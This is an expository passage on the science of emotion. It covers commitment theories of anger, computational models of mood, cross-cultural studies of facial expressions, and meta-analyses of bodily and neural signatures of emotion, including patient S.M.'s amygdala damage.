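Once a neighbour's cattle are in his wheat, a calm farmer does better by doing nothing than by suing. The neighbour can work this out, so he lets the cattle stray and the calm farmer loses £1,000. A hot-tempered farmer would be angry enough to sue anyway. If the neighbour knows this, he keeps the cattle in, and the hot-tempered farmer loses nothing. The farmer's anger would make him choose badly if the cattle got in, but it also makes that rare. Even if one neighbour in ten fails to notice his temper, he loses only £150 on average.

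Anger also keeps the farmer's preferences stable over time. Before any trespass, he wants to be someone who would sue. Without anger, he would change his mind as soon as he had to pay a lawyer.

The weak point of Frank's argument is bluffing. A farmer who looks hot-tempered but never sues deters neighbours just as well, and saves the legal fees when deterrence fails. If such farmers do better, they should become more common. With these payoffs, a neighbour gains by letting the cattle stray once the chance of a lawsuit falls below 25%, so with too many bluffers, looking angry would no longer deter neighbours. The argument therefore depends on signs of emotion that are hard to fake. Frank's example is blushing, which can expose a lie but also makes a known blusher easier to trust.

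Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, looked at how people behave, leaving the bluffing problem aside. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide €4, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept €1, so a proposer who knew this would offer no more. A responder committed to rejecting anything under €2 gets €2. People do reject low offers, and chimpanzees behave differently. But if proposers can choose their partners, they will avoid responders who often reject offers, so this commitment can also be a disadvantage.

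Good evidence supports the psychological part of Frank's argument. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* cites several experiments in which making people angry led them to punish others more, at their own expense. The evolutionary part is less secure because nobody has shown how honest signals persisted when others could fake them. People can also commit without anger. If the farmer had insurance that covered his legal fees, he could sue calmly, and the neighbour would keep the cattle in.

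### Mood and momentary happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people in a brain scanner to choose repeatedly between a certain sum and a gamble. Every two or three choices, the participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The following equation predicted their ratings:

Happiness(*t*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) CR(*j*) + *w*₂ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) EV(*j*) + *w*₃ Σ γ^(*t*−*j*) RPE(*j*)

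Each sum runs over all trials *j* up to the current trial *t*. CR is a certain reward that the person chose, EV is the average payoff of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the reward prediction error, or how far the result was above or below that average. The weights *w* show how much each matters. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of £1 won just now.

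Prediction errors had more weight than expected values. For example, winning £3 on an even chance of £3 or nothing gives an expected value of £1.50 and a prediction error of £1.50. Winning £3 on an even chance of £3 or £2 gives an expected value of £2.50 and a prediction error of £0.50. The equation therefore predicts more happiness from the first win, although both pay £3. The participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the start.

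On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the task in a smartphone app, where 18,420 volunteers played for points. The researchers divided the players into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* later fitted a similar equation to one laboratory and two online datasets and explained between 64% and 69% of the variation.

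Other results complicate the equation. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, happiness depended on information that helped people learn the task, not on the size of the reward. Keren, Zheng and colleagues found in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* that early events affected mood more strongly than recent ones, whereas the equation's forgetting factor gives recent events the most weight.

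Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, proposed a function for mood. Suppose an animal is feeding from trees after heavy rain, which has increased the fruit on all of them. If it learns about each tree separately, it will be surprised again at every tree. Eldar and colleagues think that mood carries information from one tree to the next, by keeping a running average of recent surprises and making later rewards seem better or worse than they are:

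surprise = reward − expectation

new mood = mood + η × (surprise − mood)

new expectation = expectation + η × (surprise + *f* × mood)

η is the learning rate and *f* sets how strongly mood affects perceived rewards. In this run, η is 0.5, *f* is 1 and mood starts at 0. The animal expects 10 fruits from each tree and finds 14.

| Visit | Surprise | Mood on arrival | New expectation | New expectation without mood |
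|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | +4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Tree B | +4 | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| Tree C | +4 | 3 | 13.5 | 12 |
| Tree D | +4 | 3.5 | 13.75 | 12 |
| Tree D again | +0.25 | 3.75 | 15.75 | 13 |

By tree D, the animal with a mood has learned almost the correct yield after one visit. When it returns to the same tree, its good mood makes it expect too much fruit. After two more visits, each yielding 14 fruits, its mood has fallen to about −0.9. With these settings the mood swings die out, but they would grow if *f* were above 3. Eldar and colleagues suggest that a similar feedback loop could contribute to bipolar disorder.

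Experiments give mixed support to the idea that mood affects how people value rewards. In one experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, people won or lost $7 in a wheel-of-fortune draw between two games with similar slot machines. Among those who reported unstable moods, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the draw, and losers preferred those they had played before it. In *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories*, a similar draw changed people's moods but not how well they learned, although their preferences differed one and two days later.

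### From useful to designed for

An emotion can be useful without having evolved for that use. Darwin thought many emotional expressions were leftovers from evolution or childhood. Oatley and Johnson-Laird suggest he might have cited the faces people make on the telephone as an example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists "story telling" among the common objections to evolutionary explanations of the mind.

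Ruth's anger fits four different accounts, which shows how easy such accounts are to produce and makes the fit weak evidence for any of them. Her anger interrupts her work, as Simon would expect. It makes her try harder to get her holiday back, which fits Oatley and Johnson-Laird, and it may discourage her manager from doing this again, which fits Frank. It also follows the loss of an expected reward, as Rolls would predict.

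Cases where the accounts make different predictions are more informative. For example, people swear at printers, which fits the view that anger is a response to frustrated plans better than the view that it deters others, since a printer cannot be deterred. Frank could reply that a temper crude enough to deter neighbours will sometimes be directed at things that cannot be deterred. That is plausible, but he would need to specify in advance when this should happen.

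The models of mood are harder to dismiss as stories because they make quantitative predictions. Rutledge and colleagues used the weights from the scanner experiment to predict ratings in their other experiments, with some success. That supports their account of what makes people happy, but it doesn't show what happiness is for. Eldar and colleagues do propose a function for mood, which implies that it should speed up learning when rewards rise and fall together and hinder it when they are independent. The wheel-of-fortune experiments tested whether mood biases people, but not whether the bias helps them. Even clear evidence of a benefit would not show that mood evolved because of it.

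### Control without feeling

Most of these functions seem to need a control mechanism but not a feeling. Simon assumed that feelings come from bodily arousal after the interruption, so they could not cause it. Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe a speaker who leans forward and talks loudly but doesn't feel angry until someone asks why. But they think a full adult emotion usually includes a conscious evaluation, which helps the person plan what to do next. Rolls treats feelings as part of the much larger problem of consciousness.

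The animal in the fruit-tree example needs only a number that rises after good surprises and falls after bad ones. Such a number could have functional valence, meaning it plays the causal role of pleasure or displeasure whether or not anyone feels it. *The pursuit of happiness* reports that simulated agents learned faster in many environments when they compared rewards with prior expectations, a calculation that doesn't require feeling. The people in Rutledge's experiments did report feelings, but their reports don't show that the feelings improved their learning.

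Guilt is a harder case because it seems to work by being unpleasant. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's version of the trust game, one player can keep €3 or send it to a partner, who receives double and decides how much to return. If the partner returns €4, both gain. A partner who would feel terrible about keeping everything has a reason to return some of it. But the first player only needs to know that the money will come back, so an unfelt aversion to cheating would work just as well if it were as strong and as hard to fake.

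## Studies of facial expression across cultures

If anger is an inherited program, people who have never met should scowl in similar situations and recognise each other's scowls. Comparing students in Tokyo and Chicago can't establish whether this is true, because they may have learned the same expressions from the same films. Researchers have therefore studied societies with little exposure to Western media. Most of this research tests how people interpret photographs of faces, with very little on the expressions they make themselves.

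### Ekman and Friesen with the Fore

In the late 1960s Ekman and Wallace Friesen worked with the Fore, who live in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. According to Ekman (1993), the people they tested could not have learned what the expressions meant from the media.

In a 1969 study co-authored by Richard Sorenson, Fore participants chose one of six emotion words for each photograph of a face, so guessing would give the expected answer about 17% of the time. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results. Of those who answered in Pidgin, 99% matched the smiling face to happiness, but only 56% matched the angry face to anger, 46% the fearful face to fear and 29% the disgusted face to disgust. Of those who answered in the Fore language, 56% called the sad face angry.

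In Ekman and Friesen's 1971 experiment, Fore adults heard a short story and then chose which of three photographs showed the person in it. Children chose between two photographs. In the sadness story, a man's child has died and he feels very sad. In the fear story, he is alone in his house without a weapon, and a wild pig is standing in the doorway. The results below are ranges because agreement depended on which other faces the researchers offered.

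| Story | Adults (chance: 33%) | Children (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 86–100% | 87–100% |
| Anger | 82–87% | 90% |
| Sadness | 69–87% | 76–89% |
| Disgust | 77–89% | 78–95% |
| Surprise | 65–71% | 95–100% |
| Fear, with no surprised face on offer | 64–87% | 88–100% |
| Fear, with a surprised face on offer | 28–52% | Not tested |

Most of these figures are far above chance. The happiness results are the weakest evidence, because people could pick out the smile as the only clearly pleasant face without recognising happiness in particular. The anger results are stronger evidence, because 87% of adults picked the angry face over a fearful and a sad one, which are also unpleasant. But adults had trouble telling fear from surprise, and in one comparison they did no better than guessing.

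Ekman also asked Fore participants to show how their own faces would look if they were the person in the story. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports how well 34 American students could match videos of nine of the participants to six emotion words. The students picked the intended word for happiness 73% of the time, sadness 68%, anger 51% and disgust 46%. They did no better than chance for surprise (27%) and fear (18%).

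Agreement is higher in literate societies. When Ekman and others tested people from ten cultures in 1987, at least 60% of the participants in each culture chose the expected word for each of six emotions. Participants had seven words to choose from, so guessing would give about 14% agreement. However, most of them could have learned the expressions from films, television or travel.

### Why the method affects the score

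All these studies used forced choice, in which people choose from answers supplied by the researchers. This lets people reach the expected answer by elimination. Suppose Ruth must match six faces to six words, using each word once. If she recognises four of the faces and guesses the other two, she will get five right on average, or 83%, although she recognised only 67%.

The answer options can even lead people to agree on an unexpected answer. Barrett and colleagues cite an experiment by Russell in which people given a restricted list of words agreed that a frowning face showed fear and a gasping face showed surprise. Participants can also learn during the experiment which word is meant to go with which face, because they keep seeing the same faces and words. The photographs also make the task easier, because the people in them exaggerated their expressions and early researchers selected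 a small set from several thousand.

Another problem with the Fore stories is that they described situations. Someone who hears about a bad smell may choose the face with the wrinkled nose because people wrinkle their noses at bad smells, without thinking about disgust.

In free labelling, people describe each face in their own words. Ekman cites a 1971 free-labelling study by Carroll Izard in which people from different literate cultures still agreed about most emotions. But Barrett and colleagues object that early researchers did not explain well enough how they grouped the answers. Izard's participants also gave answers such as "deliberating", "clowning" and "skepticism".

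Free labelling can also make people seem to understand less than they do. If a colleague saw a photograph of Ruth reading her manager's message and wrote "she's been let down", a researcher would have to decide whether that counts as anger, sadness or neither. Ekman objected in 1994 that much of what a face conveys is hard to put into words, that researchers have no agreed way of scoring the answers, and that many emotion words have no exact translation. Barrett and colleagues reply that translation is as much of a problem for forced choice.

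Scores from free labelling are also hard to compare with scores from choosing between two photographs. A guess between two photographs will be right half the time, but a guess will rarely match the expected word when people can say anything. Agreement of 40% in free labelling may therefore be more impressive than 60% in a choice between two faces.

### Sorting faces with the Himba

*Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) found only six published experiments that had compared Westerners with people from remote societies. The four that supplied emotion words or stories found strong agreement, but the two in which isolated groups used their own words, both by Sorenson, did not.

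Gendron and colleagues therefore varied whether participants were given emotion words within a single experiment. They worked with the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in north-western Namibia, and with visitors to a science museum in Boston. Participants sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The photographs showed six Black Americans, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants sorted them freely. The other half heard the words for these six states before they started and were reminded of them as they worked.

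Without the words, the Himba grouped the smiling faces together and the wide-eyed fearful faces together, but did not separate anger, sadness and disgust. The Americans separated anger but mixed sadness with disgust. With the words, the Americans produced six clear groups. The Himba still separated only the smiling and wide-eyed faces clearly, so supplying translated words did not lead them to sort the faces into the American categories.

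Among participants who had sorted freely, the Americans used an average of 4.5 emotion words to name their piles, and the Himba used 0.8. The Himba more often described actions, such as laughing or looking at something.

This is good evidence that the Himba don't automatically sort faces into the six Western categories, but weaker evidence that they can't recognise those emotions, since a person who calls a pile "laughing" may know that the people in it are happy. Gendron and colleagues also had no measure of how well someone would do by chance, and they point out that the Himba may have been responding to how pleasant or activated the faces looked.

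### The gasping face in the Trobriand Islands

Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, kept forced choice but made it harder to succeed by elimination. They worked in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea and spoke the local language. In the first study, 36 adolescents looked at six faces and pointed to the person they thought felt a particular emotion. They could also answer that the right face wasn't there or that they didn't know.

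All 36 participants chose the smile for happiness, and 53% chose the pout for sadness. Only 6% chose the scowl for anger, while 56% chose the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western participants usually call fearful. A separate group of 36 matched the same faces to social motives, and 69% of them chose the gasping face for threat.

In the second study, another 58 Trobriand adolescents and 58 Spanish adolescents chose which of four people was about to attack. Guessing would give 25% for each face. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl. The Spaniards' most common choice was the scowl, at 47%.

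In the first study, 39% of the Trobrianders chose the gasping face for fear, more than chose any other face. They apparently saw the same expression as suitable for both someone who is afraid and someone who is about to attack.

Basic emotion theorists can explain this as an unusual local influence on an inherited signal. Crivelli and the psychologist Alan Fridlund reply that people in several African, Amazonian and Pacific societies also use the gasping face as a threat, according to The Psychologist. The Maori make a similar face, with the tongue out, in some haka dances. Objects made by Trobrianders have shown the face as a threat since the nineteenth century, according to Boston College. These objects make a fluke unlikely, but they also suggest that the adolescents could have learned the meaning from their own culture's images. Westerners may likewise have learned to see fear in the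 same face from images in their culture.

The psychologist Jessica Tracy, quoted by Suttie (2017), still thinks something about emotional expression is universal. Tracy found that people in a remote part of Burkina Faso recognised displays of pride, and that people blind from birth could produce them. Barrett and colleagues answer that blind people can learn about expressions from conversation, books and direct instruction. They also report that blind and sighted people make similar spontaneous facial expressions, but neither group reliably makes the predicted ones.

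### Reliability and specificity

Barrett and colleagues judge whether a scowl is the expression of anger by asking how often angry people scowl (reliability) and how rarely people scowl when they are not angry (specificity). Both matter for inferring an emotion from a face.

Suppose Ruth is angry 5% of the time. She scowls in 25% of her angry moments and in 5% of the others, perhaps because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes. In 2,000 moments, she scowls in 25 of the 100 when she is angry and in 95 of the 1,900 when she is not. Only 25 of her 120 scowls, or 21%, occur when she is angry. A colleague who took every scowl for anger would usually be wrong, even though Ruth is five times as likely to scowl when she is angry as when she is not.

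Barrett and colleagues call reliability strong from 70% to 90%, moderate from 40% to 69% and weak from 20% to 39%. They apply similar cut-offs to specificity. These are some of their ratings:

| Evidence | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous faces, adults in developed countries | Weak | Unknown |
| Spontaneous faces, adults in remote societies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Faces of babies and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
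| Forced choice, developed countries | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Free labelling, developed countries | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| Forced choice, remote societies, before 2008 | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Forced choice, remote societies, after 2008 | Weak to moderate | Unsupported |
| Free labelling, remote societies, after 2008 | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Forced choice can't be the whole explanation for the early results, because later researchers used it too and found less agreement. They also studied different societies and used different stories and sets of faces. The researchers often had a stake in the answer. Ekman developed basic emotion theory, Barrett co-wrote the Himba study, and Russell, who proposed core affect, co-wrote the Trobriand one.

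Studies of spontaneous expressions provide stronger evidence against the idea that each emotion has a standard expression. Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the predicted face in only 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Most such studies took place in laboratories, where a short film may produce only a mild emotion and a person alone has nobody to signal to. But the results were similar in real competition, where only 25 of 119 winning judo fighters gave a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes.

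In *Facial expressions*, Ekman (1999) argues that people smile in several ways and that only one type, the Duchenne smile, goes with enjoyment. This would explain why people often smile when they aren't happy. However, Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people deliberately produced Duchenne smiles without being happy.

Ekman's display rules could explain why adults hide their feelings, but not why babies' faces vary so much. When researchers held down the arms of one-year-olds, 24% made the predicted angry face and 54% made the face predicted for surprise. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the predicted fearful face and 37% made the joyful one, though some of the babies may have found the stranger funny.

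In 2019 Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial expressions during emotional episodes in a remote society. Ekman had photographed the Fore in daily life, but he inferred each person's emotion from what he knew of the situation. *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society* (2017) tested 32 Trobriand adolescents with five of these photographs. According to Barrett and colleagues, the adolescents' labels matched Ekman's no more often than chance, whether they used their own words or chose from a list of nine. Because the study used only one photograph for each emotion, it is a better test of Ekman's labels than of Fore expressions in general.

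### Millions of images and videos

Computers can now code far more faces than people can. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2018 study of more than 7 million images from the internet. It found 17 facial configurations associated with the word "happiness" and its synonyms, five with anger, four each with sadness and surprise, two with fear and one with disgust.

Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, analysed about 6 million videos from 144 countries. They trained a neural network to recognise 16 expressions, such as awe, amusement and triumph, and used other software to identify each video's context, such as a wedding or a fireworks display. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world.

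This result is compatible with the low reliability that Barrett and colleagues report. If an awed face appeared in 3% of fireworks videos and 1% of other videos in every region, the pattern would be identical worldwide, even though 97% of fireworks videos contained no such face.

The study's great strength is that it measures faces in millions of real situations, including many that researchers could never stage. But the network was trained on judgements of expressions by English speakers in India, and its output does not show what anyone in the videos felt. People who post videos online have also seen many videos by others, so shared learning could explain some of the similarity.

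### What survives of universality

Irish (2025), in *The Universality of Emotion*, points out that researchers on both sides have generally argued about universality without defining it. In a survey Ekman published in 2016, 88% of emotion researchers agreed that there was compelling evidence for universals "in any aspect of emotion", which someone could accept while rejecting every claim that facial expressions are universal.

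People don't consistently make the same face when they feel the same emotion, even in the Western countries where researchers first described the expressions. Facial expressions are therefore not universal in that sense.

It could instead mean that each emotion makes a particular facial expression more likely everywhere. In laboratory studies, this holds for most of Ekman's six emotions, with fear as the main exception. The video study suggests that expressions and situations are linked in similar ways across much of the world. Researchers do not know whether the same is true in remote societies.

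A third meaning is that people everywhere see the same emotion in the same face. Smiles come closest to meeting this standard, since the Fore and the Trobrianders matched them to happiness and the Himba grouped smiling faces together. The gasping face is the clearest counterexample, because Westerners see it as fearful but many Trobrianders see it as threatening.

The most modest universality claim is Russell's minimal universality. Gendron and colleagues take it to mean that people everywhere may see similar valence and arousal in a face but use their own culture's concepts to decide which emotion it shows. This fits the Trobriand results, since fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal. Nobody has tested it properly with the Himba, because the photographs included only one pleasant expression and no surprised faces to compare with the fearful ones.

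Minimal universality would still be useful for studying choice. A researcher who filmed Ruth reading job offers could treat a smile or a grimace as a rough sign of whether she liked an offer, but would need other evidence to find out whether fear or anger made her turn it down.

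## The search for bodily and neural signatures of each emotion

Since faces identify emotions poorly, researchers have looked for better signs in the body and the brain. If anger had its own pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity, a researcher could tell whether Ruth was angry or afraid without asking her. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the idea that each emotion has such a pattern the fingerprints hypothesis. An emotion's pattern could vary a little between occasions and still be recognisable, just as two slightly different prints from the same finger identify the same person.

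### Early reports of bodily patterns

Ekman, Levenson and Friesen (1983), in *Autonomic Nervous System Activity Distinguishes among Emotions*, measured heart rate, finger temperature, sweating and muscle tension in 12 actors and four scientists who studied the face. In one task, Ekman coached them to move particular facial muscles but did not name the emotion. To make the fear face, they raised their brows and drew them together, lifted their upper eyelids and stretched their lips towards their ears, then held the face for 10 seconds. In the other task, they relived an emotional experience for 30 seconds.

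Across the two tasks, heart rate rose by an average of 8 beats per minute in both anger and fear, but by only 2.6 in happiness. Finger temperature helped distinguish the unpleasant emotions. When people made the faces, their fingers warmed more in anger than in any other emotion, including fear.

These results depended on which recordings the researchers used. They kept only the 56% of relived-emotion recordings in which people rated the intended emotion at least 4 out of 8 and felt no other emotion as strongly. When they included all the recordings from both tasks, they could still tell pleasant from unpleasant emotions, but not one unpleasant emotion from another. Ekman and colleagues took this as a reason to check that people feel the intended emotion. This check is sensible, but it limits the finding to fairly strong, unmixed emotions, and Ruth's anger about her holiday is probably mixed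 with disappointment.

Levenson later reviewed the evidence in *Autonomic Nervous System Differences among Emotions* and claimed only a limited set of differences. Other laboratories had found similar results for five of them.

### What 202 studies found

Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations*, combined the results of 202 laboratory studies that had 8,443 participants in total. The table gives average changes from a resting baseline, in standard deviations. If people's heart rates had a standard deviation of 10 beats per minute, 0.52 would be a rise of about five beats per minute. The last column estimates how much of the variation between heart-rate results reflects real differences rather than chance.

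| | Heart rate | Skin conductance responses | Real variation in heart-rate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52 | 0.45 | 65% |
| Fear | 0.49 | 0.61 | 83% |
| Sadness | 0.36 | 0.45 | 46% |
| Happiness | 0.33 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48 | None detected |

On average, heart rate rose about as much in anger as in fear, and about as much in sadness as in happiness, even though happiness and sadness have opposite valence. Sadness produced just as large a skin conductance response as anger, though it is usually calmer. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* describes heart rate as a guide to valence and skin conductance as a guide to arousal, but these averages don't fit either description well.

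Results for the same emotion also varied widely across studies. Siegel and colleagues checked whether this was because the studies used different methods, such as films in some and imagined scenes in others. None of the three groups of study features they examined explained more than about 5% of the variation for any emotion.

Barrett, one of the study's senior authors, expects this variation because, according to the theory of constructed emotion, the body prepares for whatever the situation demands. In *Variation is the norm*, Barrett denies that the variation means bodily responses are random or emotions are illusions. Siegel and colleagues couldn't test directly whether the demands of each situation explained the variation, because few studies had recorded those demands.

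No single measure distinguished the emotions, but a combination might have, so Siegel and colleagues trained a program to sort 241 sets of results into five emotions and a neutral state. It got 31.5% right, compared with about 17% for guessing evenly among the six answers and 31.1% for always answering "anger", which accounted for 75 of the 241 cases.

This was a hard test because more than half of the measurements were missing and the researchers had to estimate them. They also left out studies in which people posed their faces, the task that had given Ekman and colleagues their clearest results. Programs do better when one laboratory records everyone in the same way. In an experiment with film and music clips, a program that used heart, skin, breathing and stomach activity identified the emotion 58% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among six emotions. But with people's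 own ratings of their feelings, it was right 88% of the time.

Bodily measurements contain some information about which emotion a person is having, at least within one experiment. But researchers have not found a pattern that identifies anger across experiments. For now, they would learn more about Ruth's emotion by asking her how she feels than by measuring her body.

### One brain region for each emotion

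Researchers had also linked emotions to particular brain regions: fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, anger to the OFC and sadness to the anterior cingulate cortex. In 2012, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues tested these links by combining brain-imaging studies published between 1990 and 2007. In some studies people felt an emotion, and in others they saw or heard someone else express one.

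*Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes how Lindquist and colleagues analyzed brain studies of five emotions. For each small area of the brain, they compared how often studies of one emotion reported activity there with the average for the other four. They found that every area that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other.

The amygdala was more consistently active when people looked at fearful expressions than when they looked at other expressions. But when people felt an emotion themselves, it was more consistently active for disgust than for other emotions, and fear showed no such difference. Lindquist and colleagues concluded that the amygdala responds to things that are important, new or uncertain, as frightening things often are.

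Lindquist and colleagues' method could have missed small circuits. They counted any activity within 10 millimetres of a point, and that much brain tissue contains millions of neurons. Separate circuits for fear and disgust could lie side by side in the amygdala and look like a single active region.

### Recognising emotions from patterns of activity

Emotions could also differ in their overall pattern of brain activity, even if no single region is specific to one of them. Suppose region A is active in fear and anger, and region B is active in anger and sadness. Neither region alone identifies the emotion, but if both are active, the person is angry.

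A pattern classifier is a computer program that tries to identify emotions from activity at thousands of points in a brain scan. Researchers train it on scans labelled with the emotion each person was supposed to feel. The program estimates how strongly activity at each point counts for or against each emotion, and the researchers then test it on new scans.

Karim Kassam and colleagues, in *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, asked method actors to make themselves feel nine emotions, including envy, lust and pride. Their classifier identified the emotion from brain activity much more often than the 11% expected from guessing, even when they had trained it on other actors. In *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions* (2016), Heini Saarimäki and colleagues used films and mental imagery to produce six emotions. Their classifier also beat the 17% expected from guessing,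 even when they trained it on one method and tested it on the other. In *Distributed affective space represents multiple emotion categories*, they extended the approach to 14 emotions and again found distinguishable patterns, spread widely across the brain.

Beating chance is a modest standard. With six emotions, a classifier that was right 40% of the time would do more than twice as well as guessing, but would still be wrong most of the time.

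Kragel and LaBar (2015), in *Multivariate neural biomarkers of emotional states are categorically distinct*, developed patterns of brain activity for seven emotional states. Guessing among seven states would be right 14% of the time. The patterns were based on scans of 32 people, according to Neuroscience News' *MRI Scanner Sees Emotions Flicker Across an Idle Mind*. Kragel, LaBar and others later looked for the same patterns in 499 people resting in a scanner. The anxiety pattern was strong at the start of the scan, when people had just entered the cramped, noisy machine. In another group, the patterns predicted the moods people were about to report.

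### Why classification doesn't prove a dedicated circuit

A classifier might succeed for reasons that have little to do with emotion. If the frightening films are darker than the sad ones, for example, the classifier could learn to detect darkness. The classifiers' defenders have a good reply, because Saarimäki's classifier worked across films and imagery, and Kragel and LaBar's patterns appeared in people who weren't watching anything.

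Barrett raises a deeper objection in *Pattern classification*, on the website How Emotions Are Made. The pattern is a statistical summary, so it need not match the brain state of any angry person. Suppose there are ten clues to anger and every angry person shows six of them. A classifier that counted clues could recognise all of these people, even though two of them might share only two clues. Defenders can accept this but point out that a summary could not predict the emotions of new people unless their brains had something in common.

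*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* points out another problem, which is that researchers choose the emotion categories first and often pick examples that are easy to tell apart. Siegel and colleagues instead let a program group bodily measurements without labels, and the groups had almost nothing to do with the emotions. *Ecologically‐Valid Emotion Signatures Enhance Mood Disorder Diagnostics* (2026) used a similar method on scans of people having longer emotional experiences and found four recurring brain states. When happy and sad experiences were compared within each state, one state showed no significant differences in how brain regions were connected and another showed only a few scattered ones, so at least these two states don't correspond to happiness or sadness.

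Even a pattern that everyone shared could be the result of learning. A classifier could probably tell from a scan whether someone was reading or listening to music, but that wouldn't show that humans evolved a circuit for reading. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, the study of people at rest, leaves open whether its patterns come from inherited circuits, appraisals or construction. Barrett also co-wrote *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, which looked for such patterns across many studies but still predicted that emotions arise from general-purpose networks. Classifiers are therefore good evidence that emotions look different in the brain, but not that they come from inherited programs rather than learned concepts.

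### Patient S.M.

S.M. is a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare condition that destroyed both her amygdalae. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues showed her live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and played her frightening films. She never reported more than minimal fear. According to GBH's *What makes you feel fear* (2013), she had also told Feinstein that she felt no fear when a man threatened her with a knife. Feinstein and colleagues concluded that the amygdala plays a pivotal role in triggering fear.

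All of these threats came from outside her body. The researchers next tried carbon dioxide, because the body detects a rise in carbon dioxide much better than a lack of oxygen. *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (University of Iowa, 2013) reports that S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage each took one deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. All three gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to pull off their masks. S.M. cried for help. Afterwards, the women described the feeling as panic and said it was completely new to them.

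All three patients with amygdala damage panicked, compared with 3 of 12 healthy people. The researchers suggested that a working amygdala may normally restrain panic, but three patients are too few to establish this. If the damage made no difference and six of the 15 people panicked, all three patients would be among those six about 4% of the time.

Before inhaling the gas, many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their heart rates rose, while the patients showed no fear. Feinstein proposes that the amygdala is needed to turn information about the outside world into fear, but that signals from inside the body can cause fear by another route, perhaps through the brainstem or the insula.

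The panic shows that people can feel intense fear without an amygdala. Emotion Researcher's *What can the brain tell us about emotion* counts this in favour of constructionism. But a basic emotion theorist could say that humans inherited a separate alarm for suffocation. The result rules out the amygdala as the only source of fear, but it doesn't rule out an inherited circuit elsewhere in the brain.

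### Defensive circuits and felt fear

LeDoux thinks many researchers have confused the circuits that detect and respond to threats with the conscious feeling of fear. Much of the evidence about the amygdala comes from experiments in which an animal hears a tone and then gets an electric shock. After a few pairings, the tone alone makes the animal freeze and release stress hormones. Phelps and LeDoux (2005) describe circuits through the amygdala as essential for learning and producing these reactions. The experiments don't show what the animal feels. LeDoux told Nature (2013) that there was "very little evidence" that the amygdala "generates the conscious experience of fear".

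The carbon dioxide result fits LeDoux's distinction, because the three women felt terrified without the circuit that usually organises defensive reactions. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* also suggests that people can feel anxious after inhaling carbon dioxide without showing the defensive behaviour that the amygdala coordinates.

S.M.'s calm around snakes is harder to explain. If the amygdala doesn't produce the feeling of fear, losing it should have left her feeling afraid of snakes but less able to react. The amygdala may contribute to the feeling indirectly. An intact amygdala would direct her attention to the snake and make her heart race, and those changes would help produce the feeling. Without them, she might have felt little fear. Carbon dioxide would cause similar changes without the amygdala, so she could still feel fear when she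 inhaled it.

S.M. can therefore feel fear. Her choices could show how someone chooses when the sight of a danger doesn't frighten them, but they can't show how a person without fear would choose.

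## Experiments that change the body to see whether feeling changes

S.M. felt a panic she had never felt before after one breath of carbon dioxide, which suggests that a change in the body can produce a strong feeling. Researchers have also injected people with adrenaline, had them pose smiles, and directly controlled the heartbeats of mice. These experiments can show that the body contributes to feeling, but to show that feeling requires the body, researchers would need to find people who get no information from their bodies and no longer feel emotions.

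### James, Lange and Cannon

In *What is an Emotion?* (1884), James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. On his account, reading her manager's message directly changes Ruth's body, for example by raising her pulse, and her feeling of those changes is her anger. Most people would say that she gets angry first and that the anger raises her pulse. Carl Lange published a similar theory in 1885, but considered only changes in the circulation.

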